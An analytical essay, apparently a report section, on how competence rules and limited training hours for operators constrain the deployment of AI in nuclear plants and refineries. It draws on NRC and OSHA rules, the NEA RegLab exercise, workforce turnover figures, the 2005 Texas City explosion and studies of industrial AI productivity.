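The refinery at Port Arthur falls under a different American rule, the process safety management standard of the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). It applies to sites with large quantities of dangerous chemicals and leaves much more for the employer to decide.

| | Reactor operator | Refinery console operator |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges competence | The NRC, which issues a personal licence | The employer |
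| How | Written exam and operating test | Any method that verifies the operator understood the training |
| Retraining | Continuous, with an operating test every year | Refresher training at least every three years |
| After a change to the plant | The plant revises its training programme | The employer trains affected staff before start-up |

The last row matters most for AI. A refinery must assess the safety effects of a change to its technology, equipment or procedures before making it, and must train the operators and maintenance workers whose jobs will change before starting up the altered process. An AI controller that moves valves looks like a change of technology. An AI that only shows advice on a screen is a less obvious case because the equipment stays the same, although a new procedure for responding to the advice would count. A refinery that treats the AI as just a display could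 therefore skip the training.

Where the rule does apply, it has made competence a condition of deployment since 1992, in the same sense as Article 26. It requires less proof of competence than nuclear regulation does. A refinery could comply by training its operators for an hour, giving them a short quiz and recording that they had understood, whereas in nuclear power an NRC examiner watches a candidate handle a disturbance.

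### What AI could change in the nuclear rules

In June 2023 the NRC began checking whether its rules would still work if plants used AI. The resulting report, by the Southwest Research Institute, appeared in October 2024 and covered the regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways of meeting them. An NRC web page, updated in November 2026, summarises the result as a framework that is "generally sufficient". The page mostly uses "super intelligence" or "SI" where the agency used to write "AI", but it means ordinary tools such as machine learning for planning inspections.

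For each guide, the researchers asked whether plants could use AI within its scope, whether its wording allowed this, and whether it helped an inspector evaluate the result. They found potential gaps in 71 guides, at most about one in seven, and sorted the gaps into eight categories. Nuclear Engineering International explains each one:

| Category | Potential gap |
|---|---|
| Implied manual actions | The wording assumes that a person does the task |
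| Special computations | Too little guidance on judging calculations made with AI |
| Testing before operation | Test programmes may leave out AI systems |
| Control room habitability | Guides protect people, who may be absent from an autonomous plant |
| Periodic testing and monitoring | The wording assumes manual checks; this category has the most guides |
| Safety-related software | Existing guidance is adequate but may need additions |
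| Radiation safety | Some tasks are reserved for certified professionals |
| Training and human factors | The operator's role may change |

The questions in the training category are basic. If AI operates some of the controls, it is unclear whether operators should train only on the controls they still use, and whether the AI needs a switch for handing control back to them. Training only on the remaining controls would be cheaper but would leave a crew unprepared to take over from the AI, which was Bainbridge's worry.

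None of the institute's six recommendations is mainly about training. *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) lists four subjects for new guidance: data quality, testing for rare events, fail-safe design, and checking computations. The other two recommendations were to look at other agencies' work and to run a pilot programme.

The NRC working group that considered these recommendations preferred guidance documents, ranging from an internal desk guide to a general regulatory guide on AI. Its least preferred options included writing new regulations, relying on industry standards and doing nothing. Guidance is quicker to write than regulations and easier to correct as the technology changes. It may be enough for training, since section 50.120 already requires plants to analyse each job, and the NRC could use a guide to tell them to include the AI's failures in that analysis.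 Dennis also notes that without guidance, neither the applicant nor the reviewer can easily tell whether an application is complete.

### RegLab's trial run

Regulators in several countries have also tried to work out in advance what evidence they would want. *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), describes the first round of the agency's nuclear monitoring exercise, the one Nuclear News covered.

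RegLab is a regulatory sandbox, where companies and regulators examine a new technology together before anyone applies for approval. Regulators, plant operators and technology developers worked through a hypothetical case involving a system that looks for anomalies in live plant data. They developed the case in stages, and each group raised the problems it saw. The supporting organisations included the nuclear regulators of Canada, France, Japan, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States.

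The participants agreed that an AI system should be able to explain its output in a way that others can measure and audit, but concluded that explainability alone is not enough where the consequences for safety are high. A plant still needs several independent layers of protection, known as defence in depth, so that one failure does not lead to an accident. This fits the study of clinicians that Stein cites, in which explanations did not significantly reduce the harm done by biased AI.

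The NEA report recommends more training and competency development for AI developers and the people who use their systems in nuclear plants. Because so many regulators agreed, future guidance is more likely to cover competence. However, RegLab discussed a hypothetical system, so it could not test how much training users need or whether training helps them catch errors.

### Protection, delay and paperwork

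The best argument for competence rules is that, without them, a plant can claim a safeguard it doesn't have. Managers can write "the operator will intervene" in a safety assessment without paying to train five shifts of operators to do so, which is expensive. An accident may also harm workers and neighbours who had no say in the decision. Competence rules make the company pay for the training before it benefits from the AI.

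Training crews before deploying a system delays its benefits. Suppose a new system would prevent four shutdowns a year, but untrained crews would also follow one harmful recommendation a year that trained crews would reject. Waiting six months for training would allow two avoidable shutdowns and prevent, on average, half of one such mistake. The wait is worthwhile if a mistake does more than four times as much harm as a shutdown. That is plausible for AI that advises on refinery emergencies, but much less so for a tool that finds old maintenance reports.

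Strict competence rules have not stopped American nuclear plants from using AI widely, although the plants mostly keep it away from the controls. The training rules may be one reason for this, but the security concerns that nuclear companies reported to the IEA and the difficulty of proving that a model is reliable are at least as plausible.

A company can also comply with a competence rule on paper without making its staff competent. Sharma and Pursiainen observe that laws such as the AI Act set broad conditions for oversight but rarely specify how to meet them in practice. They find technical standards more precise, and argue for substantial investment in simulator training and exercises. Article 26 is vulnerable to this problem because a company can document that staff attended a course far more easily than that they learned a skill. Part 55 is less vulnerable because candidates have to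 perform in front of an examiner, but its operating test would show little about how they work with AI if the simulator never produced a wrong recommendation.

American nuclear law requires staff to pass a demanding test, but the test need not cover AI. European law imposes a duty specific to AI and doesn't require a test. A regulator could combine the two approaches by requiring crews to show on a simulator that they can handle failures of any AI closely tied to plant controls. Lighter rules for search tools would limit delays to deployment.

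### The regulators' own staff

Such a rule would need inspectors and examiners who can judge a crew's competence beyond checking its training records. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, raises doubts about whether the NRC will have enough staff for its work overall. The agency had a net loss of about 500 employees from July 2024 to June 2026, mostly through voluntary retirement.

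The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new powers to hire people directly, pay them more flexibly and award bonuses. By July 2026 the NRC had given 18 employees a total of $335,000 in performance bonuses but had not used the hiring and pay powers. Officials cited a recent reorganisation and the need to assess the workforce first. The planning tool for that assessment had been delayed several times, and the NRC expected to finish it in the last quarter of 2026.

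GAO's findings concern the NRC's general capacity, especially for licensing new reactors, and do not identify a shortage of AI skills. The NRC could have lost 500 people and still have enough specialists to review AI. However, the agency does think it has to build those skills. Its 2024 strategy included plans to create an "AI-proficient workforce" by hiring specialists and retraining existing staff, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Retraining gives the agency much the same problem as the plants it regulates, because employees are unavailable to review applications or examine operators while they take an AI course.

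## How training capacity limits deployment and what could ease the limit

A plant must also keep its control room staffed day and night, so how fast it can safely deploy AI depends on how many hours its crews can spend away from the controls and how long it takes to replace people who leave.

### What it takes to qualify an operator

The best figures are for American reactor operators, because each needs a personal licence. Southern Nuclear's *National Safety Month* (2021) gives the length of training as 18 months. Candidates also need experience before training. Under an NRC checklist, they can qualify with, for example, 18 months in an equivalent job at a military reactor or 27 months at a non-nuclear facility.

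Only about 60% of trainee nuclear operators got a licence in 2009, according to figures from the simulator company GSE in Nuclear News' *Southern Nuclear's Operator Jump Start* (2011). At that rate, six people in a typical class of 15 would fail. GSE assumed that each trainee's pay and benefits came to about $350,000 over a course of 18 to 24 months, so the six failures would cost $2.1 million. Overtime for existing operators, instructors' time and other costs brought the total to over $3 million. On the same assumption, pay and benefits for the whole class come to about $580,000 per new licence. GSE was providing a 20-week course that screened candidates before licence training, so it had a reason to emphasise the cost of failure.

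Most of these trainees probably drop out before they reach the NRC's exam. Candidates need at least 80% on the written paper, according to the NRC's *Examination Schedule and Results*, but few fail it. The NRC's *Licensing Process for Operators* reports that 34 of the 41 written exams held for reactor operators in the 2014 financial year had no failures. The two sets of figures come from different years, but they suggest that plants remove weak candidates during the course. If so, a plant that based its recruitment on the exam pass rate would hire too few trainees.

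Companies have found ways to shorten the training. According to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Innovative Approach to the Nuclear Initial License Operator Training*, Duke Energy cut its licence course to 12 months, from between 15 and 24 months at its six stations. Duke wanted every trainee to pass the NRC exam, but the institute doesn't give the pass rate. EPRI's course in basic theory takes new employees about four weeks instead of eight, and they can start at any time instead of waiting for a class to fill. One utility estimated its savings at $160,000 (EPRI Journal, 2024).

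Refineries decide for themselves how to train console operators, so their courses may be much shorter and cheaper. But refineries also have to fit any new training around shifts.

### A plant with 30 operators

Suppose a plant has 30 operators in six crews of five, and each crew spends every sixth week in training. Retraining and tests that are already required take up most of that week, leaving eight hours for new material. The numbers are invented, but many nuclear plants use a rota like this.

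An 80-hour course on a new AI system would fill the free hours of ten training weeks, so each crew would need 60 weeks to complete it. The plant could go faster by paying operators to attend on their days off or by hiring spare staff to cover their shifts. Either option would require 2,400 extra working hours to train the 30 operators, which a better simulator or a newer version of the AI would not provide.

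AI systems also change after a plant installs them. Suppose the supplier issues four updates a year, and each changes the system's behaviour enough to require 20 hours of training. Operators then need 80 hours of training a year to keep up. A training week every six weeks gives them about 69 free hours a year, so they fall about 11 hours further behind each year.

Small changes to these assumptions make a big difference. If updates start arriving on the day the course begins, crews catch up after *t* years, where

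free hours per year × *t* = 80 + update training per year × *t*

| Plan | Free hours a year | Update training a year | Time to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four updates, 20 hours each | 69 | 80 hours | Never |
| Three updates, 20 hours each | 69 | 60 hours | 8.6 years |
| Four updates, 10 hours each | 69 | 40 hours | 2.7 years |
| Four updates, 20 hours each, but 12 free hours per training week | 104 | 80 hours | 3.3 years |

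Skipping one update a year stops the backlog from growing, but crews would still take more than eight years to catch up. Halving the training for each update works much better. An engineer might do this by reserving simulator time for changes that affect how the AI fails, and not using it for those that only rearrange a screen.

A plant that can't train its crews quickly enough can delay software updates, which may leave known faults in place for longer. Or it can install each update on time and rely on operators trained on an older version, but then its safety assessment may be out of date.

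The result depends heavily on the figure of 20 hours of training per update. If an update needed two hours, four updates would take eight hours a year and the constraint would disappear. A plant has to estimate the training its own systems need before it can tell whether crew training limits deployment.

Instructors can also limit deployment. They have to teach the 80-hour course to six crews separately, which takes 480 hours. *Factors Affecting Hiring and Retaining the Nuclear Workforce* (Marler and Heler, 2023) reports that turnover among instructors and course developers at American nuclear plants was 8.7% in 2022, and 17.3% in companies that do not run a fleet of plants. At the higher rate, a plant with only one instructor who understands the AI would have about a one in five chance of losing that person before the 60 weeks ended.

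### Replacing the operators who leave

Marler and Heler found that turnover among nuclear operators rose from 4.1% in 2020 to 7.0% in 2022. At the non-fleet companies, it reached 10.4% in 2022. Americans were changing jobs unusually often in that period, so current rates may be lower. At about 10%, the plant in the example would lose three of its 30 operators each year.

If 75% of trainees qualify, the plant has to start four a year to replace those three. Training takes 18 months, so six people are always in training, assuming that those who fail stay until the end. In general:

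trainees at any time = (operators leaving per year ÷ share who qualify) × years of training

The same plant would need ten trainees at a time with a 24-month course and GSE's 60% qualification rate, but four with a 12-month course like Duke's and a 75% rate. Shorter training indirectly helps AI deployment because trainees use the same simulator and instructors that existing crews need for their AI course.

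New recruits are much easier to train to use the AI than working operators. Recruits have no shifts to cover, so an 80-hour course adds only two weeks to their 18-month training, whereas a working crew needs 60 weeks to fit it in. But a plant that trained only its recruits would add just three operators competent with the AI each year, and would need ten years to replace the 30 operators without that training, even if none of the recruits left.

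### Why companies may train too little

Even a company with the money to expand its training may decide not to, partly because trained people can leave and their next employer benefits without having paid. How much this matters depends on the skill. An American reactor operator's licence is valid for only one facility and ends when the holder leaves the company, so a competitor has to put the operator through its own training. The competitor still gets someone with experience who has shown they can qualify. When Marler and Heler asked managers how they retained staff, extra pay for licences or particular skills was among the most common answers.

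Employers may hesitate most to train the people who would check the AI, because those people could take their skills to another employer. An engineer who can test AI models could work in almost any industry, whereas an operator's knowledge of the errors an AI system makes on a particular distillation column is of little use elsewhere. Turnover among nuclear plant engineers rose from 6.9% in 2020 to 12.8% in 2022.

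When an operator attends a course outside the normal training week, the plant must also cover the shift, so it pays the operator to train and a colleague to run the console. This cost appears in the accounts immediately, while the benefit may not appear for decades.

Suppose extra training costs $400,000 a year and halves the annual risk of a $100 million accident, from 1% to 0.5%. It is worth buying because it prevents an average of $500,000 of harm a year. But a manager who cancels it for five years saves $2 million and has a 95% chance of seeing no accident, compared with 97.5% with the training. Nobody could notice that difference at a single plant. And if half of the harm would fall on workers and neighbours whom the company does not compensate, the company's average benefit is only $250,000 a year, which is less than the training costs, even though the training is still worthwhile when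 everyone's losses are counted.

### The training cuts at Texas City

BP's refinery at Texas City, Texas, shows what can happen when a company saves money this way. On 23 March 2005, operators restarting a unit fed liquid into a distillation tower for three hours without removing any. The tower overfilled, flammable liquid escaped from a vent stack, and the vapour exploded, killing 15 people and injuring 180.

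The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007) traces the weak training partly to BP's cost-cutting. In 1999 executives in London called for a 25% cut in fixed costs. The refinery's managers agreed to abolish the central training organisation and, for the "short term", to stop all training that OSHA did not require. Between 1998 and 2004 the training department's budget fell from $2.8 million to $1.4 million and its staff from 28 to eight. Those figures cover all of BP's South Houston operations, and the refinery received about 60% of these resources.

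The department replaced much of its classroom teaching with computer courses. These teach facts cheaply and may work well for basic theory like EPRI's, but the board found they did little to prepare operators for unusual events. The department had also pressed for simulators since 2000 without success. Its head later wrote that the refinery could have bought several simulators for every unit with the money the accident would cost.

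The unit's training coordinator spent only about 5% of his time training people. He also filled in for supervisors, scheduled staff and worked on maintenance projects. In 2003 and 2004 the budget covered training for new operators and the refresher courses required by OSHA, but not training to make existing operators more competent, which is what most AI training would be.

The cuts came while managers were expecting more of the refinery's operators, having chosen to rely on people and procedures wherever possible instead of buying new equipment. Console operators had no training in the hazards of overfilling a tower, and the planned training for start-ups and shutdowns was five hours of review a year, done during normal duties. The refinery's paperwork recorded a programme of emergency discussion drills, but auditors found no evidence that it existed. A plant that names its operators as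 the safeguard against AI errors and then cuts their training would make the same mistake.

The cuts were one of several factors in the accident. The instrument that measured the tower's level gave false readings, the high-level alarm failed, and no interlock stopped the feed. The console operator had also worked 12-hour shifts for 29 days in a row, a schedule that leaves no week for training. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (2007) concluded that inadequate training contributed to the accident, but it could not show that a well-trained crew would have prevented it. The board called on OSHA to make companies assess how downsizing and budget cuts would affect safety.

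### Factories that lost productivity after adopting AI

Savings from AI can take years to appear, so companies may have to pay for training before they have that money. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, studied American factories using Census Bureau data from 2017 and 2021. They built an index of each factory's AI use and compared it with productivity, meaning output for a given amount of labour, equipment and other inputs. Factories one standard deviation higher on the index were 1.33% less productive, after adjustments for size, industry, management and other technology.

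A second method estimated a productivity loss of about 44%. It was meant to account for any other differences between factories that chose to use AI and those that did not. This required a factor that affected productivity only through AI use. The researchers used managers' answers about whether a lack of AI expertise was a barrier. Factories that did not report this barrier used slightly over 8% more AI.

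The estimated 44% loss applies only to factories whose use of AI depended on having AI expertise, and McElheran and colleagues warn against treating it as typical. The estimate also assumes that this expertise affects productivity only by increasing the use of AI. They adjusted for management practices and the share of workers with degrees, but factories with AI experts could differ in ways the survey missed. A loss of nearly half is hard to believe for an ordinary factory. The existence of a loss is more credible than its size, because the simpler method also showed a loss.

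The study provides some evidence that missing skills slow adoption, since factories that did not report a skills shortage used more AI. But only about 12% of managers named a lack of AI expertise as a barrier, compared with 43% for cost and 28% for difficulty in finding a use. The study does not show that poor training caused the productivity losses. The 44% estimate is for factories that used more AI because they had the expertise, and they still lost productivity. A degree is also weak evidence that an operator can recognise a bad recommendation.

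The losses were worse at older factories. About half of their loss was associated with abandoning structured management practices, such as routinely reviewing performance figures and investigating the causes of problems. These routines help a factory use what its workers know. A refinery installing AI could lose knowledge in the same way if operators stopped recording small problems because they expected the software to find them.

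Early adopters that survived the initial losses later grew faster on average. The figures predate generative AI and measure productivity, not accidents. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 22.8% of factories used any AI in 2021. Still, a plant that expects gains from AI to cover worker training should plan for the possibility that it will have to pay for the training before those gains arrive.

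### Using AI to make up for missing skills

A plant that can't find more training hours can try to reduce the number it needs. It can either lower the level of competence the work requires or shift that requirement to other people, who then need training themselves.

The most direct way to ease the limit is to let AI supply the missing skill. In the OECD's survey of small firms, nearly 40% of generative AI users with a skills gap said the technology helped compensate for it, and a quarter of users with a worker shortage said it helped with the shortage. These are the firms' own assessments, and a small firm that uses a chatbot to draft a contract or an advertisement faces very different risks from a chemical plant.

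AI reduces the need for expertise when someone less skilled can easily check its work. An instructor can correct an AI-drafted quiz in minutes, but a mechanic who can't check an AI's diagnosis of a pump has to refer the diagnosis to a specialist, whose skills may already be the scarcest at the plant.

AI that helps instructors prepare courses may not get crews trained any sooner. If each hour of the 80-hour course takes ten hours to prepare, AI that halved preparation time would save an instructor 400 of the 800 hours. The crews would still need 60 weeks to complete the course, because they have only eight free hours in each training week.

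### Keeping AI to low-risk tasks

A plant can also restrict AI to work in which a mistake is easy to catch or does little harm. If each update to a document search tool needs two hours of training instead of 20, four updates take eight of the crew's 69 hours. The remaining 61 hours are just enough for three 20-hour updates a year to one system closer to the controls.

This approach reduces the competence crews need to work with AI, because they keep running the plant the way they already know. American nuclear plants have done roughly this with NIVA and similar tools. But it gives up some of the largest benefits, such as Yokkaichi's steam saving, which came from letting AI move the valves.

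A search tool is no longer low-risk when an operator consults it during a process upset, so the plant needs supervisors and engineers who can set limits on its use and notice when staff exceed them. They are a much smaller group to train than all 30 operators.

### Sharing experts between plants

Several plants could share AI specialists in a remote centre. Staffing one position around the clock takes about five employees, since a week has 168 hours and people take holidays, fall ill and attend courses. Five plants would therefore need 25 specialists to have one on every shift at each plant, but only ten to keep two on duty at a shared centre.

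Suppose each of the five plants needs help 2% of the time. If their problems are unrelated, three or more will need help at once only about one time in 13,000. But plants that use the same AI system are exposed to the same faults. If a bad update reached all five on the same night, three would have to wait for help. Installing updates at one plant first would reduce this risk, although the others would get improvements later.

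The specialists would have to learn five plants instead of one. This would be difficult, since nuclear operators in a simulator made mistakes by applying knowledge of their home plant. The crews on site would also have to recognise when to call, describe what they saw and keep the plant safe until somebody answered. Sharing therefore reduces the number of AI specialists needed, but each crew still needs most of the same skills.

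In Purdue University's *At Indiana's only nuclear reactor, engineers conduct the first experiments*, the nuclear engineer Stylianos Chatzidakis suggests that staff could monitor several small reactors from a control room hundreds or thousands of miles away, which he expects would lower running costs. But under existing American rules, an operator's licence covers a single facility, so an operator could not simply switch to another reactor when a colleague was busy.

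Sharing the training itself would be simpler. Plants that use the same AI could jointly pay for one course and one set of exercises, then add material on their own equipment and procedures. Operators would train for as many hours as before, but no plant would depend on a single instructor.

### Plants that need fewer operators

Designers can also build plants that need less from their operators. This idea partly motivated Part 53, the NRC's new rule for licensing advanced reactors. The NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Human-System Considerations for Advanced Reactors* (2021), written in preparation for the rule, examined designs that stay safe with little or no human action.

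Some of these reactors contain much less radioactive material, which limits the harm from an accident whatever causes it. Others use passive safety features, such as cooling by natural circulation, which need no pump, electricity or operator. Some have inherent characteristics that limit hazards, such as a nuclear reaction that slows down as the reactor heats up. The paper cites earlier NRC work suggesting that the safety of very small reactors might depend on "few to no operator actions". The paper also considers how the NRC could review proposals for plants without licensed operators.

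The NRC is still working out how to apply such ideas. In *Advanced Reactor Operator Licensing* (2026), it says it expects to consider alternatives to the minimum staffing rule, training by suppliers or central organisations, remote operation, and general licences. A general licence would cover anyone who met set conditions, so the NRC would not issue a licence to each person.

When a reactor relies on passive physical processes to stay safe, it depends less on its operators' competence. Some of that requirement shifts to designers, builders and inspectors, because a passive system can still fail if a part breaks. This is a good trade when many plants use the same design, since a small team of designers can improve safety at all of them, although a design error would also affect them all.

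Cutting operators because AI does their work is different from cutting them because a reactor has passive safety features. If the plant still relies on people to notice the AI's mistakes, fewer operators have to do the same oversight. The two are easy to confuse because advanced reactors often combine passive safety with more automation. Morrow and Hughes Green (2026), in *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, say these features "fundamentally redefine" what it means to operate a nuclear plant, but they still expect people to stay aware of the plant, use their judgement and intervene when needed.

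Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes a test in which researchers in Idaho adjusted the power of Purdue's reactor in Indiana without anyone on site moving a control rod by hand. They sent instructions to an auxiliary control rod, first using an automatic control loop and then a reinforcement learning model, linked to the reactor through a cloud service in Virginia.

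The test shows that remote AI control of a reactor's power is technically possible, but not that a power station could run with fewer staff. Purdue's reactor is a low-power research reactor, the AI made small corrections to hold the power steady, and the reactor's own safety systems could override it. The work also requires people who know the reactor well. Chatzidakis (2026) lists three licensed operators, including himself, on the Purdue team for a separate project on semi-autonomous control.

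Most existing plants cannot use passive designs. A refinery full of hot, flammable liquid will stay dangerous however good its software becomes, and its owners are unlikely to rebuild it to save on training.

Even a new plant that needs few operators can have trouble replacing them. If each operator has a 10% chance of leaving in a given year, a plant with 30 has about an 18% chance of losing at least a sixth of them. A plant with six has a 47% chance, because one operator is a sixth of its workforce. If a replacement takes 18 months to train, the small plant needs somebody in training before anyone resigns, or a supplier that keeps trained operators ready for several plants.
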